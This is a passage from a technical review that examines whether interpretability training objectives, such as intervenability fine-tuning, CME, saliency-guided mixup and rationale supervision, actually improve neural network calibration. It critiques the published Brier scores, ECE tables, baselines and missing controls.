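intervenability = average of [loss(g(z), y) − loss(g(z′), y)]

where y is the correct label. If corrections raise the probability of the correct class from 0.6 to 0.9, the cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.11, so this case contributes 0.40.

Maximising intervenability alone would be risky, because a network can also widen the gap by making worse predictions before the intervention. Laguna and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary prediction loss, which gives

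total loss = (1 − β) × loss(g(z), y) + β × loss(g(z′), y)

They set β to 1 in their experiments, so the first term disappears and the fine-tuning minimises the loss on edited activations. This also lets them freeze the earlier layers and the probe, so only the later layers change.

For each batch of validation cases, the procedure sets a random half of the concepts to their true values and leaves the other half at the values the probe predicted. It then edits the activations to match these concept values and updates the later layers to predict the correct labels from the edited activations. This continues for 150 passes through the validation set.

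The later layers therefore train only on edited activations, which can be quite different from the unedited ones they receive when nobody intervenes. The fine-tuning used λ = 0.8. On synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues found that activations edited with λ = 0.2 mostly stayed close to the originals, but many edited with λ = 0.4 fell outside the originals' range.

### Datasets and seeds

The paper covers seven datasets. Brier scores are available for five of them:

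| Dataset | Cases | Classes | Concepts | Validation cases | What changed between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50,000 | 2 | 30 | 10,000 | The simulated dataset |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 54,276 | 2 | 13 | about 5,400 | The initial weights |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 49,408 | 2 | 13 | about 4,900 | The initial weights |
| AwA2 (animal photographs) | 37,322 | 50 | 85 | about 7,500 | The train-validation-test split |
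| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 143 | 10,000 | Not stated |

In the synthetic data, randomly generated networks turn 1,500 input features into 30 yes-or-no concepts, and the concepts into a label. The chest X-ray networks predict whether the image shows any abnormality, and the concepts are findings such as fractures and pleural effusion. Software extracted these labels from radiologists' reports. For CIFAR-10, a language model proposed the concepts and an image-text model labelled them, so no human annotation was needed.

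Each result is an average over ten seeds. The spread across seeds includes chance differences between test sets on AwA2, but on the chest X-rays it leaves out the error from which patients happened to be in the test set. That error is small, since a Brier score between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.007 on 5,400 cases.

### The six methods

Laguna and colleagues compare the following methods:

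- The black box is trained on labels alone, using the training set.
- The concept bottleneck model (CBM) is trained from scratch on the training set, with concept labels, and all its layers learn together.
- Intervenability fine-tuning adjusts the black box's later layers as described above.
- Multitask fine-tuning adjusts all of the black box's layers to predict both labels and concepts.
- Appended-concept fine-tuning freezes the earlier layers and gives the later ones the true concept values as extra inputs, with a random half of them replaced by 0.5. At test time, every unknown concept is set to 0.5.
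- The post hoc CBM freezes the earlier layers, trains a probe to predict the concepts, and then trains new output layers on the probe's predictions.

The last four all use the validation set, which the black box did not train on.

The fine-tuning achieved its main aim. On the chest X-rays, correcting concepts did not help the original black box, but after intervenability fine-tuning, it helped the black box more than it helped the CBM.

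### Brier scores

These are the Brier scores for the labels on the test set, without interventions, as means and standard deviations over ten seeds. The CheXpert column comes from the January 2024 preprint by Laguna and colleagues, and the other columns also appear in the conference version.

| Method | Synthetic | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | AwA2 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.460 ± 0.003 | 0.444 ± 0.003 | 0.305 ± 0.009 | 0.199 ± 0.038 | 0.920 ± 0.006 |
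| CBM | 0.410 ± 0.012 | 0.427 ± 0.003 | 0.375 ± 0.013 | 0.234 ± 0.009 | – |
| Intervenability | 0.285 ± 0.014 | 0.314 ± 0.015 | 0.201 ± 0.007 | 0.195 ± 0.040 | 0.902 ± 0.021 |
| Multitask | 0.471 ± 0.003 | 0.450 ± 0.008 | 0.297 ± 0.012 | 0.178 ± 0.038 | 0.890 ± 0.014 |
| Appended concepts | 0.470 ± 0.004 | 0.459 ± 0.004 | 0.329 ± 0.013 | 0.170 ± 0.036 | 0.896 ± 0.005 |
| Post hoc CBM | 0.285 ± 0.015 | 0.301 ± 0.005 | 0.207 ± 0.005 | 0.170 ± 0.033 | 0.624 ± 0.003 |

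On the three datasets with two classes, intervenability fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.18. Each of these drops is more than 25 times its standard error, so variation between seeds cannot explain them.

The two datasets with more classes give little support. On AwA2 the improvement was 0.004, with a standard error of about 0.017. A paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper does not list the results for each seed. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was 0.018, about 2.6 standard errors, but multitask and appended-concept fine-tuning both improved the score slightly more. The post hoc CBM did far better than all three, at 0.624. Under the usual multiclass convention, always giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would score 0.9, so the fine-tuned network was no better than that on this measure.

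A lower Brier score can also come from better discrimination. The paper measures this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than guessing. On the synthetic data, AUROC rose only from 0.686 to 0.695, far too little to explain a drop of 0.175 in the Brier score. On MIMIC-CXR, it rose from 0.789 to 0.808.

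### The calibration curves

The paper's direct evidence on calibration is a set of reliability curves for the synthetic data and the two chest X-ray datasets. The curves compare the black box, the CBM and the network fine-tuned for intervenability. The fine-tuned network's curve is closest to the diagonal on all three datasets. Laguna and colleagues suggest this is "possibly, due to the regularising effect of intervenability". They do not report ECE or any other calibration error.

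Each curve is an average over ten seeds, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled and moved the curve towards the diagonal. The individual fine-tuned networks may therefore be less well calibrated than their average curve. Averaging cannot create overconfidence that none of the runs had, so the black box's miscalibration is probably real.

The curves also leave out the post hoc CBM, which would be the most informative comparison. Laguna and colleagues say they omitted the fine-tuning baselines because these were about as badly calibrated as the black box. The Brier scores of the multitask and appended-concept networks on these datasets fit that explanation, but the post hoc CBM's scores do not. They are close to those of the network fine-tuned for intervenability, and slightly better on MIMIC-CXR.

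### A consistency check on the Brier scores

The synthetic scores are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The check below, which is not in the paper, uses only the paper's published averages.

The labels in the synthetic data are balanced because the simulation splits cases at the median. Under the binary convention, always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The fine-tuned network scored 0.285, so it did worse than a forecast that ignores the input. The same is true on MIMIC-CXR, where it scored 0.314.

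An overconfident network can do worse than a constant forecast, so this is not impossible in itself. To see how overconfident it would have to be, suppose that the network's scores for positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The black box's AUROC of 0.686 corresponds to a d of about 0.69. From this it is possible to work out two reference values:

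- If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the Brier score would be about 0.22.
- If every prediction were exactly 0 or 1, with the best possible cut-off between them, the score would equal the error rate, Φ(−d/2), or about 0.37.

Complete overconfidence alone would not produce the black box's score of 0.460. A network that outputs only 0 or 1 could reach that score if it also put more than nine in ten cases into the same class. But because the scores hardly varied, it would have to do this in nearly every simulation, even though the labels are balanced.

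The fine-tuned network's score is a problem too. A calibrated network with the same AUROC would also score about 0.22, which leaves 0.064 for miscalibration. The square root of 0.064 is 0.25, so the fine-tuned network's probabilities would typically be wrong by about 25 percentage points. Errors that large are hard to reconcile with a calibration curve close to the diagonal, unless they cancelled between seeds.

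Under the summed convention, which doubles the score, the fine-tuned network's binary score would be half of 0.285, or 0.1425. This is too good to be possible. For calibrated predictions on balanced labels, the binary Brier score is 0.25 minus the variance of the predictions, and AUROC is 0.5 plus the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen predictions. No difference can be larger than 1, so the average difference is at least twice the variance. It follows that

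binary Brier score ≥ 0.25 − (AUROC − 0.5)/2

which is 0.1525 for an AUROC of 0.695. Miscalibration can only raise the score further, as long as higher predictions go with higher observed frequencies.

The probe's concept predictions in the same table do not have this problem, so it seems to affect only the label scores. The synthetic concepts are also balanced, and the probe's average AUROC of 0.716 implies a calibrated binary score of about 0.21, close to the reported 0.208.

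One possible explanation is that the code compared each prediction with the labels of all the test cases instead of only its own. Numerical software can do this without a warning if the predictions are stored as a column and the labels as a flat list. With balanced labels, the result would be

0.25 + variance of the predictions + (average prediction − 0.5)²

For a calibrated network with an AUROC of 0.695 this gives 0.28, close to the reported 0.285. It would also explain why the black box's score varied so little between simulations, since the score would not depend on which predictions were right. The black box's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.043, which should have moved the Brier score of a highly overconfident network by about 0.03, but the score's standard deviation was only 0.003.

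This remains a guess, because neither the paper nor the description of Laguna and colleagues' public code gives the formula, though the description names the scripts that evaluate the models. If the guess is right, the label scores on the two-class datasets mostly measure how extreme the predictions are. The drop from 0.460 to 0.285 would then show that fine-tuning made the network much less confident, and only the averaged curves would show that this brought its probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

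### Held-out data as an explanation

Even if the improvement is real, intervenability may not be the cause. The black box trained for 100 passes through the synthetic training set and 300 through the chest X-rays. Laguna and colleagues list a little dropout (randomly switching off activations during training) for the synthetic data and image augmentation for the X-rays, but no weight decay or early stopping. A network trained for this long is likely to be overconfident, and the held-out data alone could have corrected much of that overconfidence.

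This explanation is especially plausible for the synthetic experiment, where fine-tuning adjusts only a single linear layer with 256 weights and a bias. The 10,000 validation cases amount to about 39 per parameter, so the layer cannot memorise them and become overconfident again.

The other methods provide some evidence on this point:

| Method | Data for the final training stage | Layers trained in that stage | Input to the output layers in training |
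|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Training set | All | Activations |
| CBM | Training set | All | Predicted concepts |
| Multitask | Validation set | All | Activations |
| Appended concepts | Validation set | Later layers | Activations and true concepts |
| Post hoc CBM | Validation set | Probe and output layers | Predicted concepts |
| Intervenability | Validation set | Later layers | Edited activations |

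Multitask and appended-concept fine-tuning used the same new data but scored about as badly as the black box on the synthetic data and MIMIC-CXR. New data alone is therefore not always enough to improve the scores, although neither method is a clean test of its effect.

Multitask fine-tuning adjusts every layer. For the synthetic data, that means fitting about half a million parameters to only 10,000 cases, so the network could memorise the validation set as it had memorised the training set, which would explain its poor score.

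Appended-concept fine-tuning is closer to a fair test because it freezes the earlier layers. However, its later layers are trained with about half of the true concept values and then used without any. If the procedure masks each of the 30 synthetic concepts independently, only about one in a billion training cases has all of them missing. The later layers may keep some of the confidence they learned with true concepts.

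The post hoc CBM's results are the strongest evidence against a special role for intervenability. This method uses the same validation set as intervenability fine-tuning, but its loss has no intervenability term and it doesn't train on edited activations. It matched intervenability fine-tuning on the synthetic data, did slightly better on MIMIC-CXR and did slightly worse on CheXpert.

The post hoc CBM still uses concepts, so the bottleneck itself might be responsible. The ordinary CBM's performance is evidence against this. Its predictions also depend only on concepts, yet it scored worse on the synthetic data (0.410, compared with 0.285 for the post hoc version), and on CheXpert it was worse than the black box. The clearest difference between the two CBMs is that the post hoc version, like intervenability fine-tuning, trains its output layers on held-out data and leaves the earlier layers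 unchanged.

### How the edits could reduce confidence

Training on edited activations may make the model's predictions less extreme when there is no intervention, for a reason that has little to do with what the concepts mean. Suppose that, in the direction that matters for the label, unedited activations are 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones, and that editing pushes them out to 2 and −2. If the later layer learns a weight of 1 from the edited cases, it gives them logits of 2 and −2. Without an intervention, it gives logits of only 1 and −1, much as if its outputs had been temperature-scaled with T = 2.

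The shift that Laguna and colleagues observed in edited activations makes this plausible, but they do not report the size of the logits before and after fine-tuning. Shrinkage would not guarantee calibration either, because its amount would depend on λ and the probe, and nothing in the objective adjusts either of them to match the network's accuracy.

Training on true concept values could also make the network overconfident. If the calibration curves are right, this effect was weaker than whatever reduced the network's confidence.

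### Missing controls

The most important missing control is plain fine-tuning on the same validation cases for the same number of passes. The earlier layers would stay frozen, and the later layers would train on unedited activations with the ordinary prediction loss, which is equivalent to setting β to 0 in the total loss.

Laguna and colleagues also do not compare their method with temperature scaling, which could have used the labels in the same validation set. They cite Guo and colleagues on the overconfidence of neural networks, and that paper offers temperature scaling as a remedy.

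Laguna and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with validation sets of 50 to 10,000 cases, and found that interventions still worked well with the smallest. They report AUROC and a related measure of discrimination for these runs, but not calibration, which would have been useful evidence and needed almost no extra work to measure. If new data is the main cause of the improvement, calibration should be much worse with 50 cases, because even a layer with 256 weights can memorise that few.

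They also do not report Brier scores for predictions after an intervention, which is when the method is meant to be used. A doctor who corrects findings on an X-ray will act on the network's updated probability. Fine-tuning rewards accurate probabilities on edited activations, so probabilities after an intervention might be better calibrated than those evaluated in the paper. But fine-tuning always corrects a random half of the concepts, whereas a doctor might correct only one or two, probably those where the network is most obviously wrong.

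## Experiments with other interpretability objectives

Unlike Laguna and colleagues, Li and colleagues compared their method, CME, with temperature scaling. CME adds a penalty on the attributions of text classifiers. The penalty lowered calibration error, but on most tasks temperature scaling alone did at least as well. Most other research on interpretability objectives reports accuracy and the quality of explanations instead of calibration.

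### The CME penalty

CME adds a term to the usual cross-entropy:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ max(0, t_wrong − t_right)²

The sum covers every pair of examples in a training batch where the network gets one wrong and the other right. For each example,

t = norm of the attributions × confidence

Li and colleagues compute the attributions by multiplying the attention weight on each word in the second-to-last layer by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. They then take absolute values and apply a softmax, so the attributions for each text add up to one. The norm (the square root of the sum of squares) therefore measures how concentrated the attributions are. For a text of 20 words, it ranges from 0.22 if all words have equal attributions to 1 if one word has all the attribution.

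Suppose the norm is 0.3 for both examples in a pair, and the network's confidence is 0.9 on the one it gets wrong and 0.6 on the one it gets right. The penalty is then (0.27 − 0.18)² = 0.0081. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the confidence on the misclassified example, raising it on the correctly classified one, or changing how concentrated the attributions are.

The CME penalty compares examples with each other, so it can be zero even if the network is badly calibrated. For example, if a network is right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong, it is overconfident by about nine percentage points. CME would still not penalise it if the norms were equal.

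Attributions may also affect the penalty less than they appear to in the formula, because a softmax turns small numbers into nearly equal shares. If one of 20 words has a value of 0.5 before the softmax and the rest have 0, the norm is only 1% higher than if all the words were equal. If the values are usually this small, the penalty for texts of similar length would depend almost entirely on confidence. Li and colleagues do not report how large the values usually are, but they tested a version of the penalty that uses confidence alone. With BERT, it generally had a higher ECE than the versions with attributions, which suggests that the attributions help, though the result is for one dataset and appears only as a reliability diagram.

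### Results for CME

The experiments use BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training. Each model learned three tasks:

- In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.
- In SWAG, it chooses the most plausible of four ways to continue a description.

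These are the ECEs in percent on test data from the same source as the training data, as means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Model and task | Plain | CME | Plain, scaled | CME, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.54 ± 0.8 | 1.11 ± 0.3 | 1.14 ± 1.0 | 0.64 ± 0.2 |
| BERT, QQP | 2.71 ± 0.5 | 1.66 ± 0.5 | 0.97 ± 0.1 | 0.70 ± 0.1 |
| BERT, SWAG | 2.49 ± 1.8 | 1.16 ± 0.2 | 0.85 ± 0.4 | 0.69 ± 0.2 |
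| RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.93 ± 0.5 | 0.84 ± 0.6 | 0.84 ± 0.8 | 0.61 ± 0.2 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2.33 ± 0.1 | 1.33 ± 0.5 | 0.88 ± 0.6 | 1.16 ± 0.1 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG | 1.76 ± 1.0 | 1.24 ± 1.0 | 0.76 ± 0.7 | 0.69 ± 0.2 |

Without temperature scaling, CME had the lower ECE in all six cases. The differences on SNLI and QQP were more than three times their standard errors, while those on SWAG were less than twice theirs. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, so better accuracy does not explain the improvement.

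Temperature scaling of the plain models gave a lower ECE than unscaled CME in four of the six cases, the same ECE in one and an ECE 0.03 points higher in the other. Combining the two methods lowered ECE further in five cases, but raised it from 0.88% to 1.16% for RoBERTa on QQP. Only one of these six differences, for BERT on QQP, is more than twice its standard error.

Some of the scaled values are also too low to compare meaningfully. The SNLI test set has 4,921 cases, and the ECE calculation uses ten bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is about 98.5% confident on 3,500 of these cases, and its confidence on the rest is spread evenly between 50% and 90%. It would be right about 90% of the time, as BERT is, and sampling noise alone would give it an expected ECE of about 0.66%. CME's scaled ECE of 0.64% is therefore about what a perfectly calibrated model would get.

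### Copied baselines

The figures for the plain models match those published two years earlier in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), except for a small discrepancy on one dataset, and do not come from new training runs. The earlier paper gives only means, so the standard deviations must come from somewhere else. The same standard deviations appear in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022), which uses the same plain-model figures and does not explain where the standard deviations come from. The standard errors above are only as reliable as these standard deviations.

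The copied results come from different training settings, although copying results is common and can be reasonable. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT with a learning rate of 0.00002 and RoBERTa with 0.00001. Li and colleagues list 0.00001 for BERT and 0.00002 for RoBERTa, and they used different batch sizes. A lower learning rate can leave a network with smaller logits after the same number of epochs, so BERT might have been less overconfident in their set-up even without the penalty.

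The two methods also had different amounts of tuning. Li and colleagues tried four values of λ and chose the one with the best ECE on validation data (0.05 for BERT and 1.0 for RoBERTa). They tuned nothing for calibration in the plain models except the temperature in the scaled versions.

The results on data from other sources have a further problem. For example, Li and colleagues tested the SWAG models on HellaSWAG, a harder version of the same task. Without scaling, CME lowered BERT's ECE only from 12.62% to 11.64%. With scaling, the gap looks much larger, at 12.83% for plain BERT and 2.11% for CME.

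Different ways of choosing the temperature probably explain most of that gap. Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature on the original task. For BERT on SWAG the best value was 0.99, which changes the probabilities very little and is consistent with the slight increase in error from 12.62% to 12.83%. The best value for HellaSWAG was 3.61. Scaling made little difference to the CME model on SWAG, so its temperature must also have been close to 1. Such a temperature could not have reduced the HellaSWAG error from 11.64% to 2.11%, so Li and colleagues apparently fitted a separate temperature on labelled HellaSWAG data. Plain BERT might have improved about as much if its temperature had been fitted the same way.

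### Saliency-guided mixup

Park and Caragea changed the training examples instead of penalising attributions. Their version of mixup uses information from training to decide which examples to blend:

1. Train the network once and record, for each example, how far the logit of the correct class is above the highest other logit, averaged over the epochs.
2. Split the training set at the median of this margin into easy and hard examples.
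3. For each example, compute a "saliency map" and find the examples in the other half with the most similar and the least similar maps.
4. Train on the original example and on its blends with these two.

Saliency-guided mixup lowered BERT's ECE on SNLI from 2.54% to 1.29%. RoBERTa's ECE on QQP was slightly higher with mixup than for the plain model, at 2.47% compared with 2.33%. In all six combinations of model and task, temperature scaling of the plain model gave a lower ECE than unscaled saliency-guided mixup. The figures for the plain models again come from Desai and Durrett.

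This method probably does not involve interpretability. A saliency map usually shows which parts of an input mattered for a prediction. Park and Caragea instead use the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which for cross-entropy is the predicted probabilities minus the label. On SNLI, each map consists of three numbers that depend only on the network's output and the correct answer, so it does not show which words mattered.

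On a task with two classes, the map cannot distinguish between examples. The two gradients always add to zero, so their absolute values are equal, and the cosine similarity that Park and Caragea use to compare maps is 1 for every pair. On QQP, the "most similar" and "least similar" examples therefore depend only on how the software breaks ties or rounds numbers.

Even so, replacing the saliency-based choice with a random one changed ECE substantially on QQP. In a version with label smoothing, ECE rose from 1.70% to 5.97% for BERT and fell from 2.18% to 0.98% for RoBERTa. If the code follows the published formula, saliency cannot have caused either change. Implementation details or variation between runs can evidently produce differences of several points, so the same test on the other tasks is harder to trust.

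### Counterfactual training data

*CATFOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) used large language models to write counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of training examples. The researchers trained RoBERTa to answer questions by selecting a passage from a text, and added between 44,000 and 71,000 generated questions to the training set. They expected training on these variations to give the model more precise reasons for its answers.

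The study reports better calibration on questions from other sources, but it measures calibration with MacroCE rather than ECE. MacroCE averages (1 − confidence) over correct answers and confidence over wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two results. It is zero only if confidence is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. If confidence is the same for every answer, MacroCE is always 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model that gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5 would score about 0.40. MacroCE therefore mostly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

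The improvements in MacroCE were small. With the best of three question generators for each set, it fell from 0.474 to 0.454 on deliberately misleading questions, from 0.539 to 0.507 on trivia and from 0.502 to 0.482 on questions that require combining several facts. Giving every answer the same confidence would have scored better than any of the models on the trivia questions.

These figures also come from a second model rather than directly from the network's probabilities. Sachdeva and colleagues trained this model, called a calibrator, on 500 examples to predict whether the first model's answer was correct. For the network trained without counterfactual data, adding attribution scores to the calibrator's inputs raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 75.0% on the misleading questions and from 60.1% to 72.0% on trivia. Attributions can therefore contain information about errors that the network's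 confidence lacks, but this does not mean that training a network for better attributions would make its probabilities more accurate.

The counterfactual questions are also new training data, which can improve calibration without making the model more interpretable. To separate the two effects, a study would need to compare training on these questions with training on an equal number of ordinary new questions.

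### Supervision by human rationales

Researchers can mark the words or image regions that justify a label and train a network to use them. If this prevents the network from learning accidental patterns, it could narrow the gap between training and test performance and so reduce overconfidence. However, studies of the method tend to focus on accuracy and explanation quality rather than calibration.

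Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models on 14 versions of text classification tasks, with an added loss that compares the attention weights in the last layer with the words people had marked. They trained each model with three seeds. The average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, improved in only six to eight of the 14 tasks for each model. The largest improvement mentioned was 14%, for BERT at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The main paper reports no calibration error.

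*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) also reports little change in accuracy. They trained BERT to classify about 20,000 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, with an added loss on one of its attention maps. The overlap score between the model's attention and the human rationales was 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier method. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary BERT. The main paper again gives no calibration error.

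One of their examples suggests that training on rationales may affect confidence. Both versions of BERT wrongly classified a post comparing refugees to animals as offensive instead of hate speech. The ordinary version gave the wrong class a probability of 90%, and the version trained on rationales gave it 60%. Log loss, a proper scoring rule, penalizes the second error much less (0.95 instead of 2.63). But Eilertsen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate attention, and a method that lowered confidence on every post would produce the same change.

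Calibration would also be hard to measure on these posts because people disagree about the labels. When Eilertsen and colleagues removed 335 test posts whose labels they considered inconsistent, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. If average confidence stayed about the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy would change by about 12 percentage points, far more than most methods in this section change ECE.

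For images, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, developed a loss called CYBORG:

total loss = α × cross-entropy + (1 − α) × difference between human and model saliency

Human saliency comes from regions people marked in pictures of faces and irises, or from tracking doctors' eyes as they read chest X-rays. Model saliency maps the image regions that contribute to the predicted class. Boyd and colleagues report higher accuracy and better generalisation, and estimate that ordinary training would need 2.4 times as much data to match the result for irises and 6.1 times for X-rays. If the loss has a similar effect to more data, it might also improve calibration.

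However, they selected α by AUROC on validation data and the training epoch by accuracy, which would not have favoured calibration. Doubling all the logits of a two-class network would change neither AUROC nor accuracy, but could make the network badly overconfident.

The saliency loss does not directly limit the size of the logits either. CYBORG rescales each saliency map to run from 0 to 1, so doubling the last layer's weights leaves the map unchanged. The same is true of losses on attention, because doubling the output layer's weights does not change the attention in earlier layers. None of these losses prevents the adjustments that temperature scaling makes (see the analysis of proper losses above), so they can improve calibration only indirectly, for example by reducing overfitting.

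CYBORG could also change calibration for a reason unrelated to saliency. In several of its settings, α is below 0.5. In one it is 0.25, which makes the cross-entropy gradients a quarter of their usual size. With the training method that Boyd and colleagues use, this has the same effect on the cross-entropy part as dividing the learning rate by four. The logits may then grow more slowly and be smaller when training ends. A fair test of calibration would multiply the ordinary network's cross-entropy by the same α.

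*CAREF* (Nithisopa and Panboonyuen, 2026) does not need human rationales. It fine-tunes the language model Flan-T5 with a loss that combines a sparsity term for individual tokens with an entropy term for calibration. Its main reported results, an average accuracy of 89.04% and an explanation-alignment score of 81.00, do not measure calibration. Even if the method reduces ECE, the entropy term could be responsible, because entropy depends directly on the predicted probabilities. Crediting the sparsity term would require a comparison with the entropy term alone.

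### Calibration of concept predictions

Concept bottleneck models predict both concepts and a label, and either prediction could be miscalibrated. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares some authors with the intervenability study, measures the calibration of the concept predictions. Its method is meant to let a correction to one concept affect related concepts. For instance, if a user corrects a bird's main colour to yellow, the model should also assign a higher probability to a yellow crown.

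An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts one logit per concept. The stochastic version predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits, which includes how strongly they vary together. Vandenhirtz and colleagues tried a global version, with the same pattern of variation for every input, and an amortised version, in which the pattern depends on the input. They compared these with three other models:

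- The hard concept bottleneck model passes on only a yes or no for each concept.
- The concept embedding model passes on a list of numbers for each concept.
- The autoregressive model predicts the concepts in sequence, using the earlier ones to predict the later ones.

The ECEs of the concept predictions, in percent and averaged over ten seeds, were:

| Model | Synthetic data | Bird photographs | CIFAR-10 |
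|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 22.38 | 2.44 | 4.93 |
| Concept embedding | 23.55 | 3.25 | 7.11 |
| Autoregressive | 13.54 | 2.73 | 6.07 |
| Stochastic, global | 20.10 | 2.33 | 2.88 |
| Stochastic, amortised | 15.57 | 1.85 | 2.22 |

The amortised version had a lower ECE than the hard model on all three datasets. The standard deviations are at most 0.6 points, and much smaller on the photographs, so variation between seeds does not explain these differences. The amortised version also had lower Brier scores. However, modelling the relationships between concepts did not always help. The autoregressive model also does this, and it had the lowest ECE on synthetic data but a higher ECE than the hard model on both sets of photographs.

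The normal distribution may account for part of the improvement. To get a probability, the stochastic model draws several logits from the distribution, converts each one to a probability, and averages the results. A single logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, but if the logit varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is only about 0.78. This works like a temperature above 1, except that the amortised version can adjust it to each input. The global version is less able to do this and had a higher ECE on every dataset. A comparison with a separate temperature for each concept would show how much of the improvement requires modelling the relationships between concepts.

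These results do not show that the label predictions became better calibrated, but calibrated concept predictions can make label predictions more accurate if the model averages over the uncertain concepts. In the example from the section on mechanisms, a concept agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and the model predicts the concept correctly 80% of the time. The stochastic model would draw yes-or-no values for the concept and average the resulting label predictions. If it gives the concept a probability of 80%, the average is 77%, which is how often the label is present. If it overestimates the concept's probability as 95%, the average is 90.5%, so the label prediction is overconfident by more than 13 percentage points.

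Vandenhirtz and colleagues use the concept probabilities to choose which concept a user should correct first, starting with the one closest to 50%. Temperature scaling with one temperature for all concepts would not change this order, because it scales every logit by the same factor. Better calibration improves the choice only if it scales the logits of some concepts more than others.

### Gradient penalties and sparsity

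A gradient penalty can restrain a network's confidence or increase it, as explained above, but the effect is weaker when the penalty covers only features marked as irrelevant, as it usually does in interpretability objectives. Suppose a linear classifier uses one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, and the penalty covers only the irrelevant one. If the relevant feature separates the training classes perfectly, its weight can still grow without limit, and the classifier becomes as overconfident as it would without the penalty. But if the classifier needs the irrelevant feature to fit the last few training cases, the penalty can prevent a perfect fit and so stop the logits from growing.

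The effect of sparsity similarly depends on how the training enforces it. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights makes many of them zero and shrinks the rest, which reduces the logits, whereas a limit on the number of non-zero weights lets the remaining ones grow. In *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that sparse training made neural networks even more overconfident. They studied sparsity as a way to save memory and computing time, but their result is a reason not to assume that a simpler network is better calibrated.

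### How calibration affects explanations

When interpretable models are better calibrated, interpretability may not be the cause, because calibration can also affect explanations. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) found in *Calibrate to Interpret* that explanations of image classifiers are sensitive to calibration, and recommended recalibrating a network before interpreting it.

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (November 2025), Decker, Tresp and Buettner studied explanations that remove or alter parts of an input and record how the prediction changes. Networks often gave unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs, which made the explanations worse. Recalibrating the networks for such inputs, without changing their original predictions, made the explanations more robust and better at identifying important features.

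Common scores for explanations depend on probabilities in the same way. Kamp and colleagues use sufficiency, which is the probability of a class given the full text minus its probability given only the words in the explanation. A value near zero means that those words alone are enough for the prediction. Temperature scaling changes this score even though the network still uses the same words:

| Logit for the full text | Logit for the explanation alone | Sufficiency at T = 1 | Sufficiency at T = 2 |
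|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

Recalibration makes the explanation look slightly worse in the first case and much better in the second. It can also change attributions computed from the gradients of probabilities. With more than two classes, the gradient for one class depends on the probabilities of all the others, so a different temperature can change which word has the highest attribution.

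Sufficiency can also appear related to correct predictions for purely arithmetical reasons. Kamp and colleagues found that models classified texts with high sufficiency correctly more often. For BERT on one task, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher in the top tenth of texts by sufficiency than in the bottom tenth. If the score uses the probability of the correct class and there are two classes, any value above 0.5 guarantees a correct prediction, because the probability given the full text must then be above 0.5, and any value below −0.5 guarantees a wrong one.

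In the counterfactual study, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that models with more sufficient explanations are easier to calibrate, but their results are mixed. The model trained on questions from the generator Flan-UL2 had less sufficient explanations than the original model (about 0.48 compared with 0.51, on a sufficiency score reversed so that higher is better), yet its calibrator did better on the misleading questions.

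A more informative experiment would be to fit a temperature to both the ordinary network and the one trained for interpretability before comparing their explanations. If the difference in explanation quality disappeared, it would have come from the scale of the probabilities. Comparing the networks' calibration would still require training both on the same data, with the same learning rate and amount of tuning.

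## Ordinary regularisers and recalibration as comparisons

Temperature scaling alone did at least as well as CME on most tasks, so an interpretability objective is useful for calibration only if it adds something that methods that need less computation do not. Those methods include ordinary regularisers, which act during training, and recalibration, which is applied afterwards. Using a regulariser with temperature scaling can give worse calibration than temperature scaling alone, even when the regulariser improves calibration on its own.

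### How four regularisers lower confidence

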